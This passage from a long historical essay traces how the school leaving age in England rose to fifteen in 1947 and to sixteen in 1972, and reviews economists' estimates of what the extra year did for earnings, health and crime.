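By the next morning the dispute had leaked. On 24 January *The Spectator* welcomed the outcome in *School Till Fifteen* (1947). It expected the loss of young workers to be a handicap, but remarked that some excuse could always be found for postponing the change further. MPs kept asking for delay. When Sir Ernest Graham-Little did so because classrooms and teachers were inadequate, Wilkinson rejected the premise and answered "No, Sir" (Hansard (1947)). She restated the date on 30 January and died a week later.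 Her successor, George Tomlinson, had run the Ministry of Works while it was putting up the huts. He refused three more requests before the end of March. In April Dalton, whose committee had given a reason for delay three months earlier, used his Budget speech to praise a reform that "a variety of excuses" had held up too long (Hansard (1947)).

### What the Act contributed

Ministers mentioned the need for new legislation at every stage. Wilkinson raised it in 1945 and Cripps in January 1947. In late March Sir George Jeffreys asked Tomlinson to let children who were already fourteen go to work until there were more buildings and teachers, and Tomlinson replied that this would mean changing the law (Hansard, 1947). Yet Labour had a majority of 146 and could have passed a short Bill. The notes of 16 January record arguments about pledges, fairness and how little the economy would gain, but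 none that Parliament would refuse.

The power to delay lapsed after two years, so the clear shortage of teachers and accommodation in January 1947 no longer had any legal effect. Those who wanted a delay had to win over the Cabinet and then take a Bill through both Houses in under eleven weeks. In the formula's terms, B had replaced C + L, and nobody had to certify that the schools were ready. If section 108(3) had allowed one more order, Dalton's committee could have asked Wilkinson to sign one stating that teachers and accommodation were short.

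As happened in 1939, a government willing to legislate can override a date set in an Act. In 1947 the government was unwilling to do so, largely because Wilkinson and her colleagues had staked their reputation on the date. Her opponents would have had an easier way to win if the power to defer had not lapsed, but without her the lapse might have led only to a second suspending Act.

The fixed date gave people a reason to hurry, but it also gave them a reason to hide bad news. When officials realised in 1945 that they had underestimated the accommodation needed, they kept the problem from the Cabinet because ministers might have taken it as a plea for postponement. Education in the UK quotes the historians Nigel Middleton and Sophia Weitzman, who write that officials thought it "wiser to strike a confident note".

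### Complaints about makeshift schools

Complaints had started long before the leaving age rose. *The Times* wrote in May 1946 that it would be foolish to expect the huts to improve school accommodation much, and building restrictions still prevented councils from bringing old schools up to the new regulations. In March 1947 an MP alleged in Hansard (1947) an "almost total lack of extra teachers, books and buildings". Jeffreys asked what good it would do children to stay on in overcrowded and understaffed schools, and Tomlinson said he did not think that would prove to be the case. According to *Raising the school leaving—while learning from another age* (2012), research by Tom Woodin and Gary McCulloch found the change more controversial than historians had thought.

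Some Labour MPs feared that the teacher-training scheme would dump "hordes of ill-trained teachers" on the schools, as the Women's History Network puts it. Walter Hughes, who trained under it at twenty-nine, later looked up the official figures for Tes. Of 24,000 people accepted, 4,000 had left school at fourteen and another 9,000 had no School Certificate, the usual examination at sixteen. More than half therefore lacked the qualification that a grammar-school pupil would normally have had, though this is little guide to how well they taught. The ministry made them serve two years on probation instead of one, and according to the other article in Tes, the schools were glad to have them.

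The historian Brian Simon, quoted by Education in the UK, judged that the huts made a leaving age of fifteen "practicable - if severely uncomfortable for many children and teachers". Parliament had used the same word, "practicable", as its test for raising the age to sixteen. For fifteen, the date came first, and people made the change practicable over the next eighteen months.

### The county colleges: an Order without colleges

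Some people had argued that part-time education for young workers should come before the extra school year. It would have cost less and would not have forced more pupils on unprepared schools. The Act seemed to promise both. The government made the Order in Council for the county colleges on 10 March 1947, three weeks before the leaving age rose. Because Butler had delayed the higher leaving age by two years, the Order could name a date as late as 1 April 1950, and MPs assumed that would be the date.

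In May 1950 Tomlinson told the Commons that no county colleges "on a compulsory basis" had opened (Hansard (1950)). In 1958, eleven years after the Order, an MP asked one of his successors, Geoffrey Lloyd, which authorities had county colleges. Lloyd answered that none existed as defined in the Act, since "the relevant Sections" had not yet come into force (Hansard (1958)).

The Order set a starting date only for the councils' duty under section 43. The duty to attend, under section 44, needed a separate order from the minister, and no minister ever made one. Section 45, which required employers to tell the council when a young worker joined or left, was to take effect at the same time as section 44, and section 46 punished only offences against sections 44 and 45. Lloyd was therefore right about attendance. If he also meant section 43, he was wrong unless a later Order had revoked the first,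 and he mentioned none.

Councils had been under a duty to establish county colleges since April 1950 at the latest, but it required almost nothing of them. A county college had to be a centre "approved by the Minister", and a council had nothing to establish until he had approved centres and listed them in his order for the area. The definition did not require compulsory attendance, so a minister could have approved voluntary colleges and treated the duty as fulfilled. Tomlinson already had something close to that. In 1948–49 there were 160 voluntary day continuation schools, and 141,000 students between fifteen and seventeen were attending part-time day classes. When a Labour MP suggested that the total was low given the hopes of 1945, Tomlinson said it depended on what the hopes had been. A compulsory scheme would have covered around a million students.

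### Why the date failed here

The county colleges were delayed because builders were needed for schools. In November 1945 Wilkinson thought it improbable that the colleges could start less than three years after the leaving age went up, because of the work that councils faced on primary and secondary schools (Hansard (1945)). Four months later, in Hansard (1946), she said they were unlikely to begin before 1950, the latest date the Act allowed. By October 1949 Tomlinson expected no separate new college buildings by the following April, as Hansard (1949) records, and Kenneth Lindsay, who in 1944 had urged the department to earmark staff for the colleges at once, now asked him to put schools first. The colleges waited partly because the higher leaving age had a firmer date, which gave it first call on huts and teachers. Technical colleges did better. A ministry pamphlet on post-war building,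 published by Education in the UK, mentions a programme for them that was "being rapidly expanded".

Compulsory attendance at the county colleges had no start date, and this left ministers and councils waiting for each other. Wilkinson's deputy, David Hardman, had warned in 1946 that it would be "irresponsible" to fix one. In July 1947, four months after the Order, Tomlinson told an MP that he could not give a date until councils had submitted their plans and the ministry had approved them. The ministry had only recently asked for the plans, in Circular 139 (Hansard, 1947). A council short of builders had little reason to put up a college when nobody could say if or when students would have to attend. Percy Harris had predicted this kind of deadlock over raising the leaving age to sixteen. In April 1951 Tomlinson was still studying an advisory council's report on how to start the colleges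 in Wales, and thought it "too soon to say" what the policy would be.

The employers' role is harder to establish. They had fought Fisher's continuation schools openly, and they stood to lose each young worker for a day a week when the Cabinet was counting fourteen-year-olds as a source of labour. The ministry also depended on them for teachers. In its pamphlet *Further Education* (1947), it expected the best vocational staff to come from commerce and industry, with "the willing co-operation of those interests". But there is no 1940s equivalent of the 1918 survey in which nearly every firm rejected compulsory classes, and the 141,000 part-time students suggest that a good many employers were already releasing young people to study during working hours. Employers' reluctance probably made it easier for ministers to wait, but the shortage of buildings would have been enough to explain the first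 few years of delay.

Councils and the minister also risked little by waiting. The minister was best placed to object if a council built no colleges, but he had told councils to put schools first. If he made no attendance order, he could say that it was not yet practicable. Section 46 set penalties for young people, parents and employers, but none for a council that was late with its colleges or a minister who never set a start date.

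## 1950 to 1973: the leaving age of sixteen

Raising the leaving age to sixteen also depended on ministers who risked little by waiting. Section 35 left them to judge when the change had become practicable and set no criteria for that judgment. Butler had given most weight to reorganisation in 1944, but by 1960 his successor David Eccles was giving most weight to class sizes. Schools were a long way behind on that measure.

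Eccles gave the figures in a debate (Hansard 1960). Since 1951 the number of children in state schools had risen by nearly a million, about a sixth, and the number of teachers by about 50,000, nearly a quarter, so there were more teachers per pupil. Yet in January 1959 a quarter of primary children were in classes of more than forty and two thirds of secondary pupils were in classes of more than thirty, a total of 2¾ million children in classes above the sizes the ministry treated as upper limits.

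In the mid-1950s the ministry expected 6 million pupils in 1967, but by 1960 it expected 7 million because the birth rate had risen. More young women than expected were leaving teaching to marry. The ministry had also lengthened the training course from two years to three, which would deprive the schools of more than 10,000 new teachers in 1962. Eccles thought the longer course essential, and he may well have been right, but part of the shortage resulted from the government's own decision.

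The annual reports to Parliament, which Butler had offered in place of a date, are hard to connect with any later decision. The pressure came from the Central Advisory Council for Education (England), one of two bodies of outside advisers that the Act had set up. When the opposition moved in 1964 to censure the government over its delay, it counted the lost years from the publication of the council's report.

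### The Crowther Report

Eccles had himself asked the Central Advisory Council for Education (England) in March 1956 to report on the education of fifteen- to eighteen-year-olds. Sir Geoffrey Crowther, a former editor of *The Economist*, chaired the council, and its report is usually known by his name. *15 to 18* (1959) recommended that the government reaffirm both the leaving age of sixteen and the county colleges as national policy. Eccles admitted to MPs that he had expected a different recommendation, since he had thought full employment and rising wealth might have made the plans of 1944 out of date.

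According to the Labour MP Frederick Willey (Hansard, 1964), the council argued for sixteen because the country was wasting the abilities of children who left at fifteen, and because it was unjust to release tens of thousands of them into the labour market with so little schooling. Crowther also recommended that the government raise the age in one of the three school years between 1966 and 1969, and that it choose the year and announce it at once.

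The dates came from the population forecasts. Lord Silkin, a Labour peer who had taken part in the debates on the 1944 Bill, explained in Hansard's *The Crowther Report and Further Education* that there would be fewest children of the relevant ages in those years. The large generation born after the war would have passed through the schools, leaving enough teachers and classrooms for an extra year group. This changed the meaning of "practicable" from 1944, when Butler had spoken as though the country would gradually become ready for sixteen and then stay ready. On Crowther's figures it would be ready for about three years, so a minister who waited for certainty could miss the opportunity.

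### Eccles's four conditions

On 21 March 1944, Eccles voted to set a date for raising the leaving age to sixteen. Exactly sixteen years later, he told the Commons that the government accepted the change in principle but would not yet say when it would happen.

According to Hansard, four conditions had to be met before the leaving age could rise to sixteen. The schools would need about £80 million of building, which councils could finish within four years of being given a date. Teachers would have to be confident they could hold the interest of fifteen-year-olds who did not want to be there. The country would need about 18,000 more teachers, and Eccles would not spare any for this until he had eliminated over-size classes, which he called his "first and overriding priority". Finally, public opinion should fully support the change.

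Only the building condition came with a cost and a lead time. The Act said nothing about public support, and Eccles did not explain how he would measure it, though he thought the reaction to Crowther had already shown "great misgivings". The condition about confidence was partly circular. Eccles himself said that teachers had very little experience of less academic pupils of that age, but the main reason was that these pupils left at fifteen.

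Almost a third of fifteen-year-olds were now at school, up from a quarter three years earlier. Eccles said that the more pupils stayed on by choice, the easier it would be to fix a date for raising the leaving age. But he also listed those 70,000 additional pupils among the reasons why classes were still too large, which was his main reason for not fixing a date.

Eccles did take steps towards raising the leaving age. He accepted advice to add another 8,000 places to the teacher training colleges, on top of an expansion from 23,000 to 39,000. He thought over-size classes could disappear by 1970, and the leaving age could go up by then with only a "temporary and bearable" setback. He expected to decide before the end of the Parliament. In July an MP pointed out that the last 2,500 of the extra teachers would not reach the schools until the autumn of 1969, after Crowther's window had closed.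 Eccles replied that building the new places over three years would spread the cost (Hansard (1960)).

Silkin doubted whether any of this went further than section 35. He read the section as an obligation to move as quickly as practicable, even though it did not force the minister to act soon. He would reluctantly accept 1970 if the date were firm, because every child who started infant school that year would then know how long school would last. Stuart Hall, later a leading cultural theorist, argued in *Crowther in Cold Storage* that the real advance in Crowther's report had been the attempt to commit the government to a timetable, so that nobody would have to write the report again in 1980. Without the timetable, he found it "difficult to see what is left".

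Eccles also discussed the county colleges in the same speech. Crowther wanted them introduced after the leaving age rose to sixteen, and accepted that the teachers for compulsory classes could not be found before the mid-1970s. Eccles did not want to pay for separate buildings when about 300 local technical colleges could do similar work. He proposed to expand voluntary part-time education and to "keep an open mind" about compulsion, so section 44 remained out of force.

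### The Newsom Report

In March 1961 Eccles gave the council a second task, to study pupils aged thirteen to sixteen of average or below-average ability, the group that the higher leaving age would affect most. John Newsom, a publisher who had run Hertfordshire's schools, chaired the inquiry. In its first recommendation, *Half Our Future* (Central Advisory Council for Education (England), 1963) called on the government to announce immediately that all children entering secondary school from September 1965 would stay until sixteen.

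Tying the change to a year group automatically gave children and schools advance notice. Children would know on their first day at secondary school that the course lasted five years, and the school would have about four years to plan the final year.

Newsom's council also answered the worry about confidence, writing that no one could generalise about what these pupils could do until schools had kept them for longer and taught them in smaller classes. Pupils who stayed on voluntarily were a poor guide, since they expected to gain from it. If that is right, some of the evidence Eccles wanted before he fixed a date could only come from schools that had already begun to keep everyone on.

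### A date without an Order

On 27 January 1964 the government faced Willey's censure motion. Labour had long predicted that ministers would put off a decision until just before a general election, and one was due that year. Sir Edward Boyle, who had succeeded Eccles, used the debate to announce that the leaving age would rise to sixteen in the school year 1970–71, two years later than Newsom had proposed.

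Boyle did not claim that the schools had met Eccles's conditions. According to Hansard, he said that in 1970 they would still be 35,000 teachers short of a desirable standard, and that the higher leaving age would require about 20,000 more. The fall in pupil numbers that Crowther had relied on was no longer going to happen. The government could therefore postpone a date "almost indefinitely" or accept some years of worse staffing. Boyle called an indefinite delay "unthinkable" and concluded that setting a date must be the right decision.

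The shortage of teachers had been the reason for not naming a date in 1960, but by 1964 ministers expected it to last so long that it had become a reason to name one. Thelma Cazalet Keir had made much the same case twenty years before. James Chuter Ede, Butler's deputy in 1944, was still in the House and called out "Hear, hear" when Boyle said that a four-year course could offer little more than the old elementary schools had.

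Boyle also rejected the hope that enough pupils would stay on voluntarily to make compulsion unnecessary. At the current rate, only about 40 per cent would stay for a full extra year by 1970. Thirty per cent of sixteen-year-olds in Surrey were still at school, compared with 13 per cent in Durham and 11 per cent in West Ham, so a child's chances of staying on depended heavily on where the family lived. He hoped that the announcement itself would bring married women back to teaching and attract more graduates. Percy Harris had earlier made the same argument, that setting a date helps to create the conditions for meeting it.

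Although Boyle spoke of a "target date", he made no Order. Section 35 called for one when the minister was satisfied that sixteen "has become" practicable, but Boyle was predicting that it would become so in six or seven years. Councils, colleges and textbook publishers now had a date to plan for. However, the legal status of the leaving age of sixteen had not changed since 1944, and a later government could move Boyle's date by making another statement.

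### What the announcement set in motion

Labour won the election in October 1964 and kept the date. In December 1966 the education secretary, Anthony Crosland, told MPs that early school leaving caused a "desperate waste of talent" (Hansard, 1966). For 1968–69 the government allocated £36 million to the extra buildings (Hansard, 1968). Some councils planned to use their share for larger changes. Bedfordshire meant to spend all of its share on middle schools, and Southampton wanted to combine its share with a new system of secondary schools and colleges.

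Work on the curriculum also began early. Within a month of his announcement, Boyle said that his department was preparing proposals for a new Schools Council, with particular attention to what pupils would do in the extra year (Hansard (1964)). The council later produced working papers and projects that many local authorities drew on.

The effect on teacher training is harder to see. The announcement made little difference to how many teachers the colleges planned to train, though it had more effect on the demand for them. The colleges had 54,000 students in 1964, up from 28,000 six years earlier, and Boyle expected 80,000 by 1970, but he had accepted that figure before he announced the date. The expansion was mainly meant to reduce class sizes and make up for the longer course.

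By June 1967 the government's advisers on teacher supply had forecast a shortage of 40,000 teachers in 1971–72, when the higher leaving age would first affect schools. Crosland told an MP that he was revising their calculations and had started a 14-point programme to increase supply faster than they expected (Hansard (1967)). The Conservative MP John Biffen repeatedly asked whether other spending should come first. In March 1967 he asked if Crosland would delay the change because public expenditure was rising, and received the one-word answer "No" (Hansard (1967)), but the government delayed it ten months later.

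### The postponement of January 1968

After devaluing the pound in November 1967, the government needed to cut spending at home so that more of the country's output could be exported. Harold Wilson, the Prime Minister, announced the cuts to the Commons on 16 January 1968 (UK Government, *Public Expenditure in 1968-69 and 1969-70*, 1968). He said ministers had "no alternative" to deferring the higher leaving age from 1971 to 1973. This would save about £33 million in the first financial year and £48 million in the second, mostly on school building.

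Patrick Gordon Walker, Crosland's successor, gave the new date as 1972–73 (Hansard (1968)). The two versions agree, because the age would change at the start of that school year but most of the extra pupils would not appear until the following year.

Lord Longford, the Lord Privy Seal and leader of the House of Lords, resigned over the decision, as The Press reported in *Minister Resigns* (1968). He was the only minister to do so. Gordon Walker, whose department had lost the argument, "did not feel obliged to follow suit", as The Spectator's *Portrait of the week* put it. Boyle, now in opposition, reminded Gordon Walker that at his first press conference as education secretary he had said he was committed to raising the age.

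Boyle also thought that the £33 million saving was overstated by £5 million to £10 million. His view had some support from Gordon Walker's own estimate in Hansard that councils would have spent only 75 per cent of the £36 million building allocation, or £27 million, within the year. Wilson's total probably included Scotland, which would explain part of the gap. *Cutback* (1968), an article in the journal *Education + Training*, suggested that some members of the Cabinet had wanted a delay of four or five years, and dismissed the gain from a two-year delay as too slight to be worthwhile. But the postponement also put off the running costs of the extra year, which the government later estimated at about £20 million a year (Hansard (1968)).

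The delay was a considerable loss for pupils. Boyle had estimated in 1964 that raising the leaving age would add about 350,000 pupils to the schools. The two-year delay therefore let up to 700,000 young people leave at fifteen who would otherwise have had to stay. The number may have been somewhat lower, because voluntary staying on was growing faster than he had forecast.

In a February 1968 debate recorded in Hansard, Boyle argued that the delay had also damaged the preparations. He said London would have been ready in 1971, with half a pupil more in the average class. Elsewhere, councils that had designed new schools around the building money would have to reconsider, and some might now choose plans that would still work if the age did not go up in 1973 either. He thought schools would become fully ready only once everybody knew the change was certain, whether they liked it or not.

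Gordon Walker answered that any other saving of the same size would have meant severe cuts in universities, teacher supply or basic school building. The government was adding £8 million of new building in each of the next two years, mainly to keep comprehensive reorganisation going. Councils did not have to redesign schools already planned for a five-year course if they could use the space in the meantime. He said he "completely" rejected the argument that the delay was a chance to prepare.

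### The Order of 1972

The Conservatives returned to office in 1970, and Margaret Thatcher became education secretary. A few organisations, including two local branches of teachers' associations, asked her to postpone the change again, but she told them that it would take effect in 1972–73 (Hansard (1971)). In August 1971 her department sent councils a circular that treated 1 September 1972 as the settled date, although it had not yet laid an Order before Parliament.

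In November, Thatcher told an MP that she was "satisfied, in general terms" that the resources were adequate and that councils were applying them effectively. "Satisfied" was the key word in section 35. She still asked every local education authority to report on its preparations by 1 December (Hansard (1971)). She laid the draft Order on 1 February 1972.

Neither House rejected the Order. The period for objecting had run out by the time the Commons debated it late on 23 March, and Edward Short, the Labour MP who had tabled the motion, supported the higher leaving age anyway. He wanted to discuss maintenance allowances. Councils could pay these only for children above the compulsory age, so poor families with a fifteen-year-old at school would no longer qualify. Thatcher replied that existing recipients would keep their payments, but she refused to change the rule for later children.

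The Conservative MP John Hill remarked that some people were surprised to find Parliament only now authorising something everyone had assumed was already decided (Hansard, 1972). Councils had by then spent about £125 million on buildings. Under section 35, the Order was meant to start the change, but Boyle announced it in 1964, preparations followed, and the minister certified only at the very end that the condition had been met. The duty began seven months after the draft Order and more than eight and a half years after Boyle's announcement, and councils used the longer period to prepare.

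Thatcher described the local authorities' reports to the House that night, in a speech published as *HC S [School Leaving Age]*. Almost sixty authorities had chosen to build special units for the older pupils, and about eighty had based their new courses on the Schools Council's work. Authorities were generally confident of maintaining their pupil-teacher ratios, and many expected to improve them. There were 480 teachers' centres where staff could train and discuss the change, and in 102 areas pupils could spend part of their week at a further education college.

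These reports were more evidence than any earlier minister had collected, but councils were reporting on their own work. Most did not mention bad behaviour as a major issue. The Socialist Standard's *Raising of the school leaving age*, however, says that a government survey of about 3,000 teachers for the Schools Council found that the majority had reservations about keeping at least some of their pupils for the extra year. Thatcher's summary also covered pupil-teacher ratios, but not the over-size classes that Eccles had insisted on eliminating first. The Act had never required Eccles's test, so she was free to use another.

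By this time more than half of the age group was staying on voluntarily. Gordon Walker put the share at 48 per cent in 1968, and the Socialist Standard's *50 Years Ago*, a reprint from April 1972, gives about 60 per cent, ranging from 42 per cent in the East Midlands to 68 per cent in Greater London and the South. Short's figures for fifteen-year-olds were 46.9 per cent in the North-East and 63.8 per cent in the South-East. About two fifths of the age group would therefore stay on only because of the duty, and the share would be higher in the poorer regions.

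The higher leaving age applied to children who turned fifteen on or after 1 September 1972. Pupils could by then leave only at Easter or in the summer, a change the Crowther Report had also recommended, so the first to notice a difference were those who would otherwise have left at Easter 1973.

### Preparation or other priorities

Some people at the time thought the delay had given schools the chance to prepare properly, and the comparison with 1947 supports them. Very few of the extra rooms had been ready shortly before the leaving age rose to fifteen, whereas in March 1972 most councils had buildings, staff and courses in place or well advanced. But nearly all the building and curriculum work began after Boyle named a date. In the seventeen years before that, ministers had expanded the training colleges, for other reasons, and had done little else to prepare schools for a leaving age of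 sixteen.

The two years added in 1968 are harder to judge. Gordon Walker denied that they would leave the schools better prepared, though he had every reason to claim they would. But his own department's advisers had forecast a shortage of 40,000 teachers for 1971–72, and the training colleges kept up their output during the delay. Two more years of new teachers must have helped. Some critics still doubted that the schools had been ready. Harry Judge, who directed educational studies at Oxford, later called the change a "mindless error", a phrase an MP quoted in Hansard's *School Leaving Age*.

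Others believed that the word "practicable" had let each government put something else first. Hall said so in 1960 and Boyle in 1968, although Boyle's party had been in office for most of the delay. The record largely supports them, but the governments had different kinds of reasons. Eccles put younger children in crowded classrooms ahead of fifteen-year-olds because the same teachers could not serve both. This was a judgement about what the schools could manage, roughly the kind Butler had asked ministers to make. Wilson's government, by contrast, postponed the change to help the balance of payments. Section 35 did not distinguish between these reasons or require either government to show that a leaving age of sixteen was impracticable.

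If the Act had set a date, postponing the change in 1968 would have been harder, though perhaps not by much. Wilson announced in the same statement that secondary schools would stop providing free milk, which would need legislation. He had a large majority, and if his ministers were willing to take a Bill through Parliament to save the cost of milk, they would probably have done the same to save £81 million on the school leaving age. But they would have had to defend the Bill clause by clause, with Longford on the back benches, and MPs would have had a vote on the new date. As it was, ministers could postpone the higher leaving age for two years without changing the law.

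## What the extra school year did for pupils

Since the 1990s, economists have been trying to measure what the extra school year was worth. Their estimates bear on how much the young people who left at fifteen lost through the postponement of 1968, and on whether pupils did worse after the hurried start of 1947 than after the prepared one of 1972.

### Comparing people born a day apart

People who leave school early tend to earn less and die younger than people who stay, but they also tend to come from poorer families, so schooling alone may not explain the gap. Economists can use the leaving-age laws to separate the effect of schooling from that of family background. A child born on 31 March 1933 could leave at fourteen, while a child born the next day had to stay until fifteen. For the leaving age of sixteen, the cutoff fell between births on 31 August and 1 September 1957. Children born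 just before and just after a cutoff should be alike on average in everything except how long the law kept them at school. If their later earnings or health jump at the cutoff, the extra schooling is the likely cause. This method is called regression discontinuity.

Many pupils would have stayed on anyway, so researchers have to scale the result:

effect of one extra year = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in average years of schooling

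If average schooling rises by half a year at the cutoff and earnings rise by 3 per cent, a full extra year raises earnings by about 6 per cent. This estimate applies only to people the law kept at school. In Britain, they made up about half of those covered by the 1947 change and a quarter of those covered by the 1972 one, according to *The Effect of Education on Adult Health and Mortality* (Clark and Royer, 2010). Similar laws in the United States affected only about 5 per cent.

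### Earnings after 1947

The best-known estimate of how the 1947 rise in the leaving age affected earnings was very high. *Estimating Average and Local Average Treatment Effects of Education* (Oreopoulos, 2006) used national household surveys from 1983 to 1998, covering about 57,000 people in Britain who had turned fourteen between 1935 and 1965. The share leaving school at fourteen fell from 57 per cent to under 10 per cent within about three years. At the cutoff for the new leaving age, average schooling rose by 0.44 years and earnings by about 6.5 per cent, so a full year of school appeared to raise earnings by nearly 15 per cent. The margin of error was wide, from about 3 to 27 per cent.

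In *Forced to be Rich?* (2009), Devereux and Hart could not reproduce this result from the same surveys. They worked through the calculations with Oreopoulos and found mistakes in his computer code, and he published a correction in 2008. After the correction, his sample and method gave a return of 6 to 7 per cent, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. He had also pooled men and women without allowing for the difference in their average pay. When Devereux and Hart allowed for this, the return fell to about 3 per cent.

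Employers had to complete one survey from their payroll records, covering a random 1 per cent of workers from 1975 to 2001. It showed a return to an extra year of schooling of 3 to 4 per cent for men and none for women. The household surveys showed a return of 4 to 7 per cent for men and none for women.

Even the gain for men may not be real. Both papers fitted a single curve through about thirty years of births and looked for a step in it, but the size of that step depends on the curve chosen. Dolton and Sandi (2017, quoted in Clark and Cummins, *Does Education Matter?*, 2020) found returns of 5 to 6 per cent with more flexible curves and 0 to 3 per cent with simpler ones.

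Damon Clark's *School quality and the return to schooling in Britain* (2023) avoided much of this problem by using government earnings records that gave dates of birth, which allowed comparisons of people born much closer to the cutoff. The central estimate was a return of about 1 per cent, and the results ruled out anything above 5.5 per cent. Clark also split the men in the household surveys by when they had left school. The gain was close to zero among those who had left by fifteen. It appeared among men who had stayed until sixteen or later, which is hard to explain if the extra year caused it, because the 1947 change had hardly affected their schooling.

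The earnings records only covered people from age thirty-eight, so they could have missed a gain that faded before then. If the people who had to stay until fifteen had earned more when young, one would expect them to be more likely to own a home later, but they were not. On the present evidence, the extra year did little or nothing for the average pupil's pay.

### Poor schools or hurried ones

Clark considered and rejected the explanation that this happened because the extra year began before the schools were ready. More than 95 per cent of the pupils affected were at secondary modern schools, which took most children who did not win a place at a grammar school. Average class size in these schools rose from 31.2 pupils in 1947 to 33 in 1948, then fell to 31.7 by 1951. A temporary shortage should have harmed the first pupils to stay on the most, but leaving them out of the analysis made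 little difference to the results.

The test cannot rule out harm that lasted longer. The hut programme was still behind schedule in July 1948, so later pupils may have had much the same conditions as the first. A national average can also hide bad local shortages, and Devereux and Hart mention that a few districts for a while could not provide enough places.

Still, the secondary moderns had deeper problems than a shortage of huts. In January 1947, before the leaving age rose, 32 per cent of their classes had more than thirty-five pupils, compared with 5 per cent in grammar schools. After the war, the country spent a little over a third as much on each of their pupils as on each grammar school pupil. Before the war, fewer than a tenth of teachers in such schools had a degree, compared with four fifths in grammar schools. The ministry encouraged practical lessons and discouraged academic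 courses that might lead to examinations. Most of the schools now kept pupils until fifteen instead of fourteen, which was still a year below the usual age for taking the School Certificate.

Clark thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that the pupils could have gained nothing from another year at any school, because that would mean 80 per cent of British children had nothing to gain from school after fourteen at a time when about 60 per cent of Americans were finishing high school. W. J. Gruffydd had warned in 1944 about older pupils rereading the same tattered books. More huts would not have solved that problem, and a later start would have done so only if the schools had used the time to change what they taught.

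### Qualifications after 1972

Raising the leaving age to sixteen kept pupils at school until they were old enough to take the main public examinations. Grenet (2013), in *Is Extending Compulsory Schooling Alone Enough to Raise Earnings?*, compared this change with a 1967 French law that also raised the leaving age to sixteen. Each extra year of compulsory schooling raised hourly wages by 6 to 7 per cent in England and Wales, but the effect in France was close to zero.

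The share of people with no qualifications dropped sharply in England and Wales but did not change in France, and Grenet takes this to be the main difference between the two reforms. Devereux and Hart found no increase in academic qualifications after 1947, which fits this view. Two countries that also differed in other ways are too few to prove that qualifications were the main difference, but the explanation is plausible because employers can see a certificate more easily than an extra year in a classroom.

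The wage gain is less certain than it looks. Clark and Cummins report that in 2019 Delaney and Devereux used the employers' payroll survey and found no statistically significant effect of the 1972 change on average earnings between twenty and sixty. Delaney and Devereux's best estimate for men was still 6 per cent, almost the same as Grenet's figure for wages. The two results are compatible if the gain was real but too small to detect reliably with the survey.

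### Health and length of life

Clark and Royer compared death rates by month of birth and found that the 1947 change had no significant effect on them. Of the people in their study, 18.4 per cent died between the ages of forty-five and sixty-nine, and the change could not have lowered that by more than 0.08 percentage points. They also found little effect on smoking, exercise or blood pressure. Oreopoulos had found that people reported better health after the change, but he compared whole years of birth, a method that Clark and Royer showed can be misleading for some health outcomes.

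They doubted that poor schooling could explain their result because they then believed the 1947 change had raised men's earnings. Clark's later paper removed that objection. If the extra year taught pupils little that was useful at work, it may have done little for their health for the same reason.

For the 1972 change, the study could follow people only from age twenty to forty-four, when deaths are rare. About 2.4 per cent died, and the study could rule out only a fall in the death rate of more than 0.34 percentage points across the whole age group. The change kept about a quarter of the group at school, so the death rate among those pupils could still have fallen by more than one percentage point.

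*The causal effects of education on health outcomes in the UK Biobank* (Davies and colleagues, 2018) did find that staying at school because of the 1972 change reduced the risk of diabetes and of death, whichever way the researchers ran the analysis. It used UK Biobank, a medical database of about half a million volunteers who were between forty and seventy when they joined. Those born nearest the birth-date cutoff for the change were around fifty when they joined, so this result does not directly contradict the weaker one for younger adults.

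UK Biobank does not represent the country. Only 5.47 per cent of the people invited took part, and 41 per cent of those studied had a degree, compared with 28 per cent of the population of similar age. In a follow-up paper, *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income* (2023), Davies, Dickson and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting each person who had left school at fifteen about 34 times and everyone else about 12 times. This corrects the proportion of early leavers, but those in the sample would still be unrepresentative if healthier early leavers were more likely to volunteer.

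The follow-up also compared people with different genetic variants linked to staying longer in education, and found broadly the same pattern for diabetes, heart attacks, strokes and deaths. This makes it more plausible that education in general improves health. But the comparison used the same volunteers and measured all schooling, not just the year the law added.

The economic historian Gregory Clark and his co-author Cummins instead used birth and death records for the whole population. They found no gain in lifespan from either change, or from the earlier rise to fourteen under the Fisher Act, although for the 1972 change they could track survival only to age forty-five. They also matched men to the 1999 electoral roll and found that those made to stay at school longer did not live on more expensive streets. Whole-population records are safer evidence than data from volunteers, so the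 case for a health benefit after 1972 remains weak, at least up to middle age.

*No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (2025) used brain scans from UK Biobank and an analysis plan published in advance. It found no lasting difference in the brains of people who had to stay in school until sixteen.

### Truancy and crime

Before the leaving age rose to sixteen, teaching unions, chief police officers and politicians, including the future Chancellor Nigel Lawson, predicted a surge in truancy and juvenile crime. The historian Nicola Sheldon finds no perceptible jump in truancy after any of the rises in the leaving age, though her short article, *Can compulsion work?*, gives no figures for those years.

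The school rolls, at least, support her for 1947. Figures collected by Clark and Cummins show that 40 per cent of fourteen-year-olds were enrolled at the end of 1946, 85 per cent a year later and all of them by January 1949. The 85 per cent was about as high as the law could have produced, because roughly a quarter of the children who were fourteen at the time had turned fourteen before 1 April and were free to leave. But the figures do not show how many enrolled children played truant.

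Sheldon thinks several years' notice helped families accept each change. If so, families did not need the eight years' notice they had before 1972, since councils and parents in 1947 had known the firm date for only about eighteen months.

The extra school year may have reduced crime, not increased it as predicted. Machin and colleagues, in a 2011 study summarised by Clark and Cummins, found that the 1972 change reduced criminal convictions between the ages of eighteen and forty-five by 11.6 per cent for each extra year of schooling. But the study covers adults who had already left school, so it does not show what the bored fifteen-year-olds who had worried the police did at the time.

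### Whether waiting paid off

None of these studies compares pupils in well-prepared schools with pupils in badly prepared ones. Each change began on one date across the country, which is ideal for measuring the effect of the extra year but makes the effect of readiness hard to measure. To test that effect directly, researchers would need to know which schools had their huts and teachers in 1947, and then follow their pupils into work.

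The better wage results after 1972 are weak evidence for waiting, because the 1972 change differed from the 1947 one in more than its timing. Only the 1972 change kept pupils in school until an examination. It also affected a smaller share of the age group, in a school system partway through replacing grammar and secondary modern schools with comprehensives. *The effects of compulsory schooling on health* (Gehrsitz and Williams, 2023) covers only the 1972 change in Scotland, partly because the 1947 change coincided with other reforms, including the building of new schools.

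The people who wanted to start the extra year in 1947 and improvise were probably right that a rushed start would do little lasting damage. Classes grew by about two pupils, children enrolled, and there is no sign that staying on lowered their later earnings. But supporters of the 1947 start also expected the extra year to improve children's prospects, and it seems to have done very little for most pupils.

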